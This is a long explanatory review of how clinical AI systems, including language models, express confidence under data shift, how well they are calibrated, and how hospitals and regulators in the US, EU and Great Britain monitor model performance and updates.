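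Suppressing uncertain predictions can also make the software look fairer than it is. If the hospital measures accuracy only on displayed predictions, it may be high for two groups of patients even though one group rarely gets a prediction. A fair comparison has to include the share of cases in each group that get a prediction and the clinicians' errors on the rest.

Prediction sets have a similar problem. In *Fair Conformal Predictors for Applications in Medical Imaging*, Lu, Lemay and colleagues (2021) set a separate threshold for each skin type in a model of 114 skin conditions, so that every group would get the same coverage. They also sensibly measured differences in set size, since a group can have equal coverage and still get larger sets. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment with ordinary photographs, people tended to be less accurate when the sets were larger.

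### Which formats clinicians have tried

Developers have proposed more ways of displaying confidence than anyone has tested on clinicians.

| Format | Who tried it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Score from 0 to 100 | 125 clinicians (Jabbour and colleagues) | Wrong scores lowered accuracy |
| Percentages for two options | Medical students (Khanna and colleagues) | Less influence from right and wrong advice alike |
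| Histogram of probabilities | 15 pharmacists (Lester and colleagues) | More bad bottles caught, more good ones rejected |
| Range of survival times | 51 oncologists (Parikh and colleagues) | Better estimates, same decisions |
| Prediction set | Online participants (Zhang and colleagues) | Better than other displays on hard altered images |
| Category in words | Nobody in a trial; suggested in an interview (Lu and colleagues) | Unknown |
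| Traffic light | Nobody in a trial; proposed by van Daalen and colleagues | Unknown |

The rows aren't comparable, because the tasks, the people and the measures of success all differ. No trial compared all four formats (percentage, interval, category and set) on the same clinicians' task. In the oncology trial, the researchers invented the algorithm and chose the range themselves, so the range was not a real confidence interval.

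Clinicians ask for simpler confidence reporting than researchers tend to test. Lu and colleagues interviewed four clinicians from a large hospital system. A radiologist with 15 years' experience said "Don't overwhelm the radiologist with 83% or 87%", and wanted labels such as "highly confident" and "uncertain" instead. Two of the others suggested hiding low-confidence predictions in some clinical situations. Four clinicians are too few to represent the profession, and the formats they prefer may not lead to better decisions. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, people who used prediction sets got slightly more answers right than the others, but weren't willing to pay more for the sets.

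Lu and colleagues argue that prediction sets suit medicine because doctors already think in lists of possible diagnoses. This is plausible, but doctors also rank those diagnoses by danger. Before giving a clot-dissolving drug for a stroke, they have to rule out bleeding in the brain, even if it is the least likely diagnosis. A conformal set leaves out an unlikely diagnosis however dangerous it is, unless the developers give that diagnosis its own threshold.

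The traffic light comes from the thymus tumour study by van Daalen and colleagues. They worry that a numerical threshold would become a "magic cutoff" that doctors apply without thinking, as has happened with a fixed value for telling benign from malignant lesions on PET scans. A traffic light shows colours instead of the number, and each clinic should set the limits between colours to suit its own model and the consequences of a wrong diagnosis. But these limits are also cutoffs, and the doctor can no longer see how close the patient is to one.

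They more usefully suggest attaching an action to the warning. When uncertainty is high, a doctor could ask a colleague, order a biopsy, or wait if the disease progresses slowly. In the trial by Jabbour and colleagues, the message told clinicians that the AI had no answer, but not what to do next. A message such as "pneumonia not assessed, please check for it" might prevent some of the missed diagnoses. Jabbour and colleagues suggest more training, so that clinicians remember to consider the conditions the software skipped.

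### Confidence that a shift has degraded

None of these trials with clinicians or medical students tested displayed confidence that a shift had made unreliable. The pharmacists' images all came from one mail-order pharmacy, and the students' questions came from one bank of exam questions. The oncologists' algorithm was accurate by design, and Jabbour and colleagues knew the correct answers when they chose which predictions to withhold. Only the experiment by Zhang and colleagues included a deliberate shift, and its participants labelled everyday photographs.

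The trials were also short, taking the pharmacists about an hour and the 259 clinicians about 20 minutes, whereas a doctor who has used a model for two years has learned when to trust it. That experience may mislead the doctor once the scanner changes, or it could help the doctor notice strange results before the monitoring does. Trials this short can't show which happens more often.

A direct test would not be difficult to design. Radiologists could read X-rays from the hospital where the developers calibrated the model and from another where its calibration is known to fail. The study would randomly assign each radiologist to see no AI output, the prediction alone, the prediction with its confidence, or only the predictions above a confidence threshold. The main outcome would be how many wrong predictions radiologists accepted on X-rays from the second hospital, and whether displaying the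 confidence raised or lowered that number.

Displaying confidence could make clinicians more likely to accept wrong predictions. In the tests described earlier on chest X-rays from another hospital, one network's average confidence in its wrong answers was 76% after temperature scaling, a figure a radiologist would probably find reassuring. Prediction sets might not warn clinicians either. The sets that helped people with altered photographs had grown to 30 or 91 labels, which made the uncertainty obvious. At the new eye clinic in the previous section, however, a doctor would have seen short lists that looked certain but were wrong for about a third of patients.

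## Confidence and shift in clinical language models

A language model answers a clinical question by writing text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, it calculates a probability for every possible next token. A classifier gives one probability for each diagnosis, but a language model can express the same diagnosis in hundreds of ways. *Confidence Measurement Metrics in Multimodal Large Language Models for Ultrasound-Based Radiology Cases* points out that the model's text may also sound confident when its probabilities are widely spread.

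### What can shift

Hospitals usually don't know what data a language model was trained on. Kellogg, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models require a new form of oversight*, argue that most clinical tasks probably fall outside that data anyway, because vendors train the models on general text rather than for one task in one population. A hospital therefore has no original sample to compare new cases with, and has to build a comparison sample from a period when staff checked the model's work.

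A language model's inputs can change in ways that wouldn't affect a risk score based only on laboratory values, such as when a hospital adopts a new documentation template. Performance can also depend on the language used. *Safety That Does Not Transfer* (2026) tested six models on three medical conditions, and all of them answered competently in English. One of the most advanced models also followed national guidelines in Hausa, a West African language, but less advanced models didn't show the same competence in Hausa as in English. The test was small, with 128 answers scored by two Hausa speakers who had no clinical qualifications.

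Staff can also shift the inputs by rewriting the prompt. In *Evaluating large language models for diagnostic reasoning from unstructured clinical narratives*, a study of epilepsy, adding solved examples to the prompt raised the models' average confidence by about 14%, and adding an expert's reasoning raised it by 21%. A confidence threshold chosen with one prompt may therefore be wrong for another.

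The most abrupt change comes when the vendor replaces the model, which it may do without telling the hospital. Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting*, studied a known update to an AI scribe, software that drafts clinical notes, in the rheumatology department at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF). Their detector works like a betting game:

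1. Before each new note arrives, the program uses the earlier ones to guess what has changed. For example, it may bet that redundant text has become more common.
2. It compares the new note with 30 reference notes. If 30% of those contain redundant text, a new note with redundant text scores 0.7 and one without it scores −0.3.
3. The program adds one unit of imaginary money to its total and stakes half of the total on the bet. The total then grows by 35% or shrinks by 15%.
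4. It raises an alarm when the total reaches a limit, such as 1,000.

If nothing has changed, the bets break even on average, and false alarms occur no more than about once per 1,000 notes. If the rate of redundant text rises from 30% to 90%, the alarm comes about 20 notes after the program starts betting on that increase.

In the test, detectors that kept revising their estimate detected the update faster than those with a fixed measure. But the update had improved the drafts. Doctors had to restructure them or delete unnecessary text less often, and many rheumatologists said the notes were better. Without the rheumatologists' feedback, the decline in edits could also have been a sign of automation bias, with doctors approving drafts they should have corrected.

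Kellogg and colleagues propose monitoring each capability of a model, such as summarising, across all the tools that use it. In their invented example, three summarising tools each omit information too rarely for anyone to notice a pattern, but pooling their errors shows that the omissions happen when the input is too long. Pooling could also hide a serious failure in a single tool, just as an overall AUROC can hide one in a subgroup.

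### Ways to obtain confidence

The simplest way to get a language model's confidence is to ask for it. Boie, Reis and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models*, had each model answer a question, then asked in a second prompt how certain the answer was, from 0 to 100. This works with any product, but the model generates the number as text, and nothing forces it to match the model's accuracy.

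For a multiple-choice question, a program can instead read the probabilities the model assigns to the tokens A, B, C and D. On 2,487 American exam questions, *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions* found that these probabilities had better Brier scores than stated confidence for every model, although GPT-4o's scores were close, at 0.09 against 0.10. Token probabilities can still be badly wrong. In *Uncertainty-Aware Calibrated Clinical Text Classification with Large Language Models* (2025), the small medical model AlpaCare-7B was almost totally confident but right only 5.4% of the time. Some vendors don't release token probabilities, and in free text these probabilities mix uncertainty about the diagnosis with uncertainty about the wording.

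Semantic entropy avoids the wording problem by measuring whether repeated answers agree in meaning. The program asks the same question several times, with some randomness in the choice of tokens, and puts two answers in the same group if each implies the other. With $p_k$ for the share of answers in group $k$, *HalluScan* (2026) gives the formula as

$$H=-\sum_k p_k\log p_k.$$

Suppose a model explains a patient's chest pain ten times. Six answers mean pulmonary embolism, whether they call it "PE" or "a clot in the lung", three mean pneumonia and one means a heart attack. With logarithms to base 2, the entropy over these three diagnoses is 0.44 + 0.52 + 0.33 ≈ 1.30. It would be 0 if all ten answers agreed and 3.32 if all ten differed. A model that gives the same wrong answer ten times also gets 0, so low entropy doesn't prove that an answer is right.

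In *Mind the Gap*, Testoni and Calixto (2025) compared these approaches on 1,810 clinical exam questions with ten open-weight models. Semantic entropy did best overall, but it needed ten answers per question. With the smallest model, Llama-3.2-3B, semantic entropy was best at separating right answers from wrong ones but among the worst calibrated.

Conformal prediction works for multiple-choice questions much as it does for a classifier. In *Calibration and Conformal Prediction for Medical Question Answering in Arabic and English* (2026), the prediction sets reached their target coverage in every setting but were informative only when the model was accurate.

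Conformal filtering extends the idea to free text. A program splits each answer into separate claims and scores each claim, for example by how many repeated answers support it. It records the highest score of any false claim in each of 99 answers that experts have checked, and uses the 90th smallest of these scores as a cutoff. It deletes every claim in a new answer that scores at or below the cutoff. About 90% of the filtered answers will contain nothing false, if the new answers are exchangeable with the checked ones. The guarantee doesn't cover omissions, so a summary still counts as correct if filtering removes a true statement about a penicillin allergy, or even if it removes everything.

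### Calibration on exam questions

Boie and colleagues tested stated confidence on 2,000 questions from MedMCQA, a collection based on Indian medical entrance exams, with 100 from each of 20 specialties. Calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy among answers with similar confidence.

| Model | Correct answers | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 88.6% | 6.0 points |
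| GPT-5 | 91.1% | 6.3 points |
| GPT-5-mini | 88.6% | 9.1 points |
| GPT-5-nano | 84.6% | 9.2 points |
| Gemini 2.5 | 90.4% | 9.4 points |
| GPT-4o | 85.7% | 12.7 points |

Averaged over the models, the calibration error ranged from 4.1 points for skin diseases to 14.1 for social and preventive medicine. With 100 questions per specialty, chance alone would give a perfectly calibrated model an error of roughly 2 to 4 points, so the best two results understate how well calibrated the models are.

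*When Confidence Fails* (Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues, 2026) also found an improvement between generations, using 500 questions from the same collection. GPT-4o was 91% confident on average and right 78% of the time, while GPT-5 was 81% confident and right 83% of the time. The small open model Mistral-7B was 99% confident and right half the time. But *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) found that current models were still too confident on average across a range of tasks outside medicine.

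Tahermazandarani and colleagues then replaced the correct option in each question with "insufficient information to determine the correct answer". GPT-5 chose this option less often than GPT-4o (19% of the time against 38%), but it also gave fewer wrong answers with confidence above 80% (19% of questions against 43%). GPT-5's average confidence fell to 69%.

The test doesn't quite support their conclusion that the models don't recognise missing information, because the questions still contained all the clinical details and only the right answer was missing from the list. Rejecting "insufficient information" was therefore reasonable for a model that had worked out the diagnosis, and "none of these" would have been a fairer option. In another test, warnings that details might be missing barely lowered confidence. But no details were missing and accuracy stayed the same, so a well-calibrated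 model would not need to lower its confidence.

### From exams to patient records

Exam results may overstate a model's ability if the questions were in its training data. *Would an LLM Match into a Residency?* (2026) therefore reports calibration separately for a Spanish exam held after every model in the study had been released.

Patient records are also much harder than exam questions. In Testoni and Calixto's study, the open model Llama-3.1-70B answered between 75% and 93% of questions correctly in ten of the eleven specialties. In *Uncertainty-aware large language models for explainable disease diagnosis*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave the same model and three others real notes from the Boston database MIMIC-IV, with the diagnosis removed. The four models named the right disease in only 20% to 22% of cases. The tasks differ, because the exam offers four options, while the notes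 averaged 1,640 words and half had some evidence deleted. But a model that still reported the 80% confidence suited to exams would be overconfident by about 60 percentage points on these notes.

Other tests closer to clinical practice also found poor calibration, mostly in older models. *Patient-Facing Radiology Communication with LLMs* tested GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Grok on explaining radiology findings to patients. Their stated certainty was almost unrelated to their accuracy, and they presented 88% of the worst errors with high confidence. *Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning* found that, on problems that require flexible clinical reasoning, even confidence estimated from agreement among repeated answers was too high, including for the reasoning models o1 and DeepSeek-R1.

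Good average calibration can also hide a failure on one kind of case. In *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning* (2026), a model was slightly underconfident overall. But when signs of Alzheimer's disease and depression conflicted, it was right in only four of nine trials, though its confidence averaged 73%. Nine trials are too few for a reliable estimate, but doctors would most want a warning in cases like these.

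### Training models to recognise missing evidence

Zhou, Wang and colleagues also trained the four models to recognise when a note lacks the evidence for a firm diagnosis, and called the result ConfiDx. They collected official diagnostic criteria and used AI agents to mark the evidence for each criterion in the notes. They then deleted part of that evidence from half the notes. ConfiDx learned to name the disease, explain the diagnosis, judge whether the evidence was complete and identify what was missing.

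| Models and test notes | Incomplete notes recognised |
|---|---|
| Original models, Boston | Under 6% |
| ConfiDx, Boston | 59% to 66% |
| ConfiDx, Boston, diseases absent from training | 47% on average |
| ConfiDx, University of Minnesota | 50% on average |

The improvement is large, but it shrinks at a new hospital, and the table leaves out false alarms. The paper's other accuracy figures imply that the best version also flagged about 20% of the complete notes. Half of the test notes were incomplete, whereas a survey the paper cites found missing information in 13.6% of American primary care visits. At that rate, the best version would raise about 90 correct flags and 170 false ones per 1,000 notes. ConfiDx also explained its flags poorly, correctly identifying only 21% to 25% of the missing evidence.

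The claim that ConfiDx beats much larger commercial models is based on 35 published case reports. On the 20 reports from one source, the best commercial model, DeepSeek-R1, was right 65% of the time, while the ConfiDx versions were right at least 80% of the time, a difference of as few as three reports. The other commercial models were GPT-4o, o1, Gemini 2.0 and Claude 3.7, all now old.

The paper also reports that ConfiDx improved experts' recognition of uncertain cases by 10.7% in a test with 200 notes. The experts entered their own diagnosis first, then saw the model's output and reconsidered. Reconsidering might have helped even without ConfiDx, and the test had no control group that reconsidered without it. Experts working alone did better than ConfiDx alone on every task, and seeing its output didn't substantially improve their diagnoses.

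Another approach is to make the model ask for missing information. Managed Healthcare Executive's *Overcoming the overconfidence problem* (2026) describes BODHI, a framework that raised one model's rate of asking an appropriate clarifying question from less than 8% to 97%. Its developers have tested it only on written cases.

### Trials with physicians

Access to a language model doesn't reliably improve physicians' diagnoses. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 American physicians scored 76% with a model and 74% without one, although the model alone scored 16 points higher than the unaided group. Managed Healthcare Executive describes a Pakistani trial in which 58 physicians scored 71.4% with a model and 42.6% without one.

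How a model presents its advice may explain some of this variation. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 101 American radiologists to four groups. Each radiologist diagnosed 20 published cases, either alone or with advice from GPT-4 in one of three formats.

| Advice | GPT-4's own accuracy | Gain over no advice | Wrong advice followed |
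|---|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis | 75% | 5.0 points (could be chance) | 25% to 31% |
| Five diagnoses in order of likelihood | 65% for the first, 80% for all five | 2.5 points (could be chance) | 63% to 80% |
| One diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 points | 30% |

Radiologists shown step-by-step reasoning followed wrong advice less often than those shown a list of five diagnoses, but about as often as those shown a single diagnosis with little or no explanation. Spitzer and colleagues' conclusion that the reasoning helps radiologists catch the model's errors therefore holds only in comparison with the list. The reasoning group had more correct advice to follow, and was more likely to follow it when the explanation contained mistakes.

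The figures for wrong advice are also uncertain, because GPT-4 was wrong on only four to seven of the 20 cases, depending on the format. When the researchers kept only the cases on which all three formats were equally right or equally wrong, step-by-step reasoning had no significant advantage, but this also removed the cases on which the format was likely to matter most. The medical students in Wuhan, described in the previous section, followed wrong advice more often when it came with an explanation, so the evidence doesn't support using explanations as a safeguard against automation bias.

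A trial in real clinics is more reassuring. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* tested whether doctors copied the assessments a chatbot gave them. A classifier could barely distinguish these doctors' notes from those of doctors without the chatbot. But this result doesn't show what the doctors did when the chatbot was wrong.

### Which earlier methods carry over

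Methods for risk scores and image classifiers carry over best when a language model chooses from a fixed list of answers.

| Method | Fixed list of answers | Free text |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | Works if token probabilities are available | Needs one confidence score per answer, and experts to mark answers right or wrong |
| Conformal prediction | Works as for a classifier | Becomes a filter for claims |
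| Shift detection | Works with the hospital's own reference sample | Works on numerical summaries of the text or yes/no questions about it |
| Bootstrap and deep ensembles | Impractical, because they require training many models | Impractical for the same reason |
| Distance from the training data | Unavailable if the vendor keeps the data private | Unavailable for the same reason |

In the study of Arabic and English exam questions, temperature scaling removed most of the calibration error of two open models with a single parameter. Repeated answers can partly replace an ensemble, although they all come from one model, as with Monte Carlo dropout.

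A vendor's update to the model can invalidate every threshold and correction, even if the patients and the notes stay the same. To detect this, a hospital can keep a few hundred questions about its own records, with expert-checked answers, and rerun them after each known update and at regular intervals in between. *Automating Clinical Information Retrieval from Finnish Electronic Health Records* (2026) adds a check that needs no expert answers, in which the hospital asks each question in two wordings and counts how often the model's answers agree.

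## What regulators require and what hospitals monitor

Medical device law in the United States, the European Union and Great Britain places most duties on the manufacturer, so a hospital that reruns test questions after a vendor's update usually does so by choice. All three require manufacturers to report serious harm, but they differ on whether anyone must check for a gradual loss of accuracy. The table shows the rules as of December 2026.

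| Duty | United States | European Union | Great Britain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor performance in use | Only for particular devices | Yes, since 2021 | Yes, since June 2025 |
| Report serious harm | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Report a decline that has not caused serious harm | Some malfunctions only | Yes, if it forms a significant trend | Yes, if it forms a significant trend |
| Follow a pre-approved plan for updates | Optional, in law since 2022 | In the AI Act, not yet in force for devices | Guiding principles only |
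| Show confidence in each prediction | No general duty | No general duty | No general duty |

### United States

Every device manufacturer must report adverse events and run a quality system, as the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) explains. Each adverse event report starts with an incident that somebody connects to the device, and a slow loss of accuracy may never produce one. If the sensitivity of a sepsis alert falls from 80% to 70%, the extra missed patients look just like the ones it missed before. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can order follow-up studies of particular devices, but no general rule requires manufacturers to measure whether a model is still accurate.

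The FDA can regulate software only if it legally counts as a device. In 2016 Congress excluded some decision-support software from that category, on conditions that include letting clinicians independently review the basis for its recommendations. Since January 2025, a separate federal rule has required vendors that supply predictive models inside certified health-record software to tell hospitals how each model performed on outside data and how they check it over time. This is probably the closest US law comes to requiring disclosure of uncertainty, although it concerns the model as a whole and not the individual patient. The requirement may not last, because a proposed rule would remove more than half of the certification criteria, including requirements on decision support, according to *AI resources* from ECRI, an American nonprofit that evaluates medical technology.

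Most of what the FDA has published about monitoring is nonbinding guidance, and some of it is still in draft. In January 2025 the agency issued draft guidance on managing AI devices throughout their life. It asked for comments on performance monitoring and on what to tell users, according to Healthcare IT News' *FDA offers new draft guidance to developers of AI-enabled medical devices*. The final version was a second-tier priority on the FDA's list for fiscal 2026. It was still unfinished on 2 October 2026, when Taylor (2026) reported in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that the agency had moved it to the top tier for the next 12 months.

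Congress used the FDA's 2026 funding law to order a report on any legal changes the agency needs to oversee the performance and safety of AI devices after deployment.

In a paper of 18 August 2026 on generative AI devices, the FDA considers accepting more uncertainty before approval and relying more on monitoring afterwards, according to Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026). Katten's *FDA seeks public feedback on regulatory approach* notes that the paper is for discussion only and proposes no change of policy. Accepting more uncertainty before approval would be risky as long as nobody has a general duty to monitor the devices afterwards.

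### The European Union and Great Britain

The EU's Medical Device Regulation, which has applied since May 2021, goes further than US law. It requires manufacturers to collect data on a device's performance throughout its life, and it defines an incident to include a deterioration in performance. Manufacturers must report serious incidents within 15 days, and sooner after a death. They must also report a statistically significant rise in less serious incidents if it could affect the balance of benefit and risk. However, each manufacturer chooses its own method for detecting such a rise and can count only the incidents it hears about.

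The EU's AI Act of 2024 will require hospitals to monitor a high-risk system as its instructions describe, and to suspend it and tell the manufacturer if they have reason to think it presents a risk. The instructions must state the system's accuracy and any known or foreseeable circumstances that could reduce it, which might include a different make of scanner. As adopted, the Act applies these duties to most AI medical devices from August 2027. In late 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying this to 2028 and, separately, exempting medical devices from most of the requirements.

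In June 2025, Great Britain introduced surveillance rules similar to the EU's. British regulators have so far offered advice on drift rather than law. The working group behind the review by Rotalinti and colleagues recommends judging drift by its speed, size, cause and impact. By these criteria, a sudden tripling of mammography recalls after a software update would call for a faster response than a gradual rise in the average age of a hospital's patients.

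### How a predetermined change control plan works

The FDA evaluates a device at one point in time and expects it to stay largely the same. A manufacturer that retrains a model would therefore often need a new authorisation. A predetermined change control plan lets the manufacturer get specific changes authorised in advance. Congress authorised these plans in 2022, and the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) describes them in detail. The FDA reissued this guidance in August 2025.

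One of its invented examples is software for intensive care that sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable. The manufacturer wants to reduce false alarms by retraining the model. The process, based on the 2024 text, would go like this:

1. The manufacturer writes a plan with three parts: the intended changes, a protocol for making and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks.
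2. The FDA reviews the plan together with the device. If problems with the plan remain, the manufacturer can withdraw it and the FDA can still authorise the device.
3. An event named in the plan triggers retraining, such as the arrival of enough new data or a drift in the data.
4. The manufacturer retrains the model and tests it on data kept separate from the training data. Suppose the original sensitivity was 90% and the plan allows a loss of at most 2 points. The new version passes if it raises significantly fewer false alarms and the whole confidence interval for its sensitivity lies above 88%.
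5. If the new version passes, the manufacturer documents the change, updates the labelling, informs users and releases it without a new application. If it fails, the manufacturer can't release it under the plan.
6. The manufacturer monitors the new version and may return to the previous one if problems appear.

The test should compare the new version with the original device as well as with the latest version, so that small losses can't add up over several updates. This comparison can require a lot of data. If the new version's true sensitivity is 90%, the manufacturer needs roughly 1,800 patients who became unstable to have an 80% chance of showing that sensitivity is above 88%.

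A manufacturer's change plan covers only the changes it describes. In the FDA's examples, a manufacturer can extend a skin-lesion product to new smartphones whose cameras meet the plan's specification, but not to a thermal camera. A planned retraining of ventilator software also needs a new application, because the manufacturer used a different reference standard from the one in its protocol. A manufacturer that departs from its plan and releases a significant change anyway risks seizure of the product or an injunction.

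These plans therefore suit foreseeable changes, such as gradual drift or a new scanner with known specifications, but would probably have helped little with a sudden shift such as Covid-19. They also permit updates without requiring them. The FDA does not count it as a deviation if a manufacturer never makes the planned changes, so an authorised plan does not assure a hospital that anyone will correct the model.

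The guidance recommends telling users that a device has a plan and, after an update, summarising its current performance and the data behind the change. It also lists questions for manufacturers to consider, such as whether users can decline an update and whether there is a plan to monitor performance in practice or a reason not to need one. Another question is how the manufacturer will track misdiagnoses "that do not meet the criteria for an adverse event", which the binding reporting rules tend to miss.

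### What authors should report

TRIPOD+AI, which Collins, Moons and colleagues published in April 2024, is a reporting guideline with a 27-item checklist for papers that develop or test a clinical prediction model. It has no legal force of its own.

Several items concern shift. Authors should describe how the evaluation data differ from the development data in setting, eligibility criteria, outcome and predictors, and compare the distributions of important variables. They should report any updates to the model and, if they compared performance between hospitals, any differences they found. They should also explain how users should handle poor or missing inputs. In Kopanitsa's study, such inputs accompanied the loss of calibration.

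Studies that follow the checklist should report confidence intervals for performance measures, including for key subgroups, but no item calls for an interval around an individual patient's risk. Collins later co-wrote the paper in which Riley and colleagues argue for reporting this uncertainty, so a future version of the checklist may include it. The checklist also covers only the written report of a study, and a model can drift long after publication.

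### What hospitals check

In a 2023 national survey, about 65% of American hospitals reported using predictive models (Nong et al., *Health Affairs*, January 2025). Of those, 61% had tested models for accuracy on their own patients and 44% had tested them for bias. In the 2024 survey, about four in five hospitals with predictive AI said they evaluated its accuracy and monitored it after launch. These figures are self-reported, and a "yes" could mean anything from continuous monitoring to a single check of one model.

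*AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight* (Yesil, 2026) reviews 12 studies of clinical AI deployments. None reported a formal mechanism for continuing clinician oversight, although nearly all had involved doctors in development and testing. Yesil concludes that monitoring after launch was entirely absent, but the review doesn't show this. Researchers often write about a deployment soon after launch and may leave out its later governance, and a technical team can monitor a model without a formal role for clinicians. The sample is also small. Even if the 12 were a random sample and none had such oversight, up to about 22% of all deployments could still have it.

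There is also little evidence about patient outcomes. Shroff (2026), in *FDA-cleared AI devices rarely have patient outcome data*, reports that only 34 of 1,357 AI devices authorised by the FDA were linked to registered prospective trials, and that researchers had evaluated only three using outcomes that matter directly to patients, such as death or readmission. Not every device needs such a trial, since software that measures the size of an organ may only need to measure it correctly. But when a hospital monitors the accuracy of a device that does need one, it usually has no trial showing that the device helped patients. As the radiotherapy example showed, a model's AUROC can rise while its use harms patients.

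### Who can switch a model off

A hospital needs to decide in advance who can switch off a model. The University of Michigan could switch off its sepsis model quickly in April 2020 because it already had a committee responsible for clinical AI.

Duke University's health system has a more formal oversight programme for clinical algorithms. Each model goes through development, a silent trial on live data, an evaluation of its effect in limited use, and general deployment, and needs approval to move from one stage to the next. The silent trial tests the model on current local patients before clinicians can act on its predictions, so treatment prompted by them can't distort the results. Reviews continue after deployment.

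Marcus Schabacker, the head of ECRI, argued in November 2026 that health systems should decide who has authority over a tool before they introduce it. Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026) divides this authority into decisions to override the device immediately, suspend it across a unit, and bring it back into use. A nurse or surgeon may need to override the device within seconds, while bringing it back requires evidence that the problem is fixed.

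Schabacker also doubts that human review alone offers much protection. A hospital can require a clinician to look at every X-ray the software reads, but the look may be brief, so the hospital has to audit how often reviewers catch the software's serious errors. For example, it could give reviewers old cases that include known software errors and count how many of those errors they accept. This test would also measure automation bias, which researchers in the British monitoring trial suspected but couldn't confirm.

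### ECRI's work with the FDA

At the same event, on 18 November, Schabacker announced that the FDA had contracted ECRI to help develop a way to track AI devices in hospitals. ECRI (2026) confirmed the contract on 3 December. According to *FDA Contracts Post-Market AI Monitoring Infrastructure* (Yesil, 2026), a group of American hospitals will supply 12 months of data for public dashboards and independent evaluations. Recruitment runs until March 2027, so the project has no results yet.

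The system could reveal problems that no single hospital has enough cases to detect, but twelve months of data include only one winter and can't show a decline over several years. The hospitals that join may also be those that already have the staff to monitor their models, in which case the dashboards would make the average hospital look safer than it is.

ECRI now also accepts reports of AI errors through its network for reporting device problems, which dates from 1972. In ECRI's survey, 9% of respondents said that an AI error had reached a patient or affected a decision about care. The survey doesn't show what share of patients or AI outputs were affected. Voluntary reports can reveal new kinds of failure, but they can't give an error rate, because nobody counts the cases in which the software worked or its error went unnoticed.

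### Who should run and pay for monitoring

In October 2026 the telehealth advocacy group ATA Action asked the FDA to hold manufacturers of generative AI devices accountable (Pennic, 2026, *ATA Action Responds to FDA on Generative AI Medical Devices*). The argument for making manufacturers responsible is that they know the model, can retrain it, and can observe its performance in many hospitals. In the earlier sepsis example, one hospital needed about 109 days to collect the 109 cases required to detect a fall in sensitivity from 80% to 70%. A manufacturer with data from 20 such hospitals could collect that many cases in less than six days.

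Detection is this fast only if sensitivity falls at every hospital, as it might after a faulty software update. If sensitivity falls to 70% at only one of the 20 hospitals, the pooled figure drops by half a percentage point, and the manufacturer will probably miss it. The hospital is better placed to find that failure because it knows when it changed its scanner, laboratory test or billing codes, and it has the patients' outcomes.

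Nong and colleagues found that hospitals with high operating margins and those in larger health systems were more likely to evaluate their models locally. Relying on hospitals to do this work would therefore tend to leave patients at poorer, independent hospitals with models that nobody has checked locally. Those hospitals may also be too small to collect enough cases for an evaluation, even if someone pays for the staff.

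Manufacturers and hospitals both have reasons not to look very hard for declines in a model's performance. A manufacturer that finds one may have to report it or recall the product, and a hospital may have to explain why it kept using the model. This is an argument for monitoring by an independent body such as ECRI, though that would also need funding. Harvey (2026) writes in *Sharp focus* that the UK, the EU and the US all shifted more of their oversight of medical AI to its real-world use during 2026, and warns that this will help patients only if it is properly enforced and funded.

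According to RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models*, Scott Gottlieb, a former head of the FDA, wants Congress to create separate rules for models that academic hospitals build for their own use. He argues that the law should neither treat these models as commercial devices nor leave them unregulated. The Congressional Research Service notes that others think existing device law is flexible enough.

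For commercial products, it is more practical for the manufacturer and the hospital to divide the work. The manufacturer can pay for the monitoring software, state the performance it expects and give notice of every update. The hospital can supply data on patient outcomes, investigate local changes and keep the power to switch the model off. A purchasing contract could require all of this without any new law, although a small hospital may have little power to negotiate such terms.
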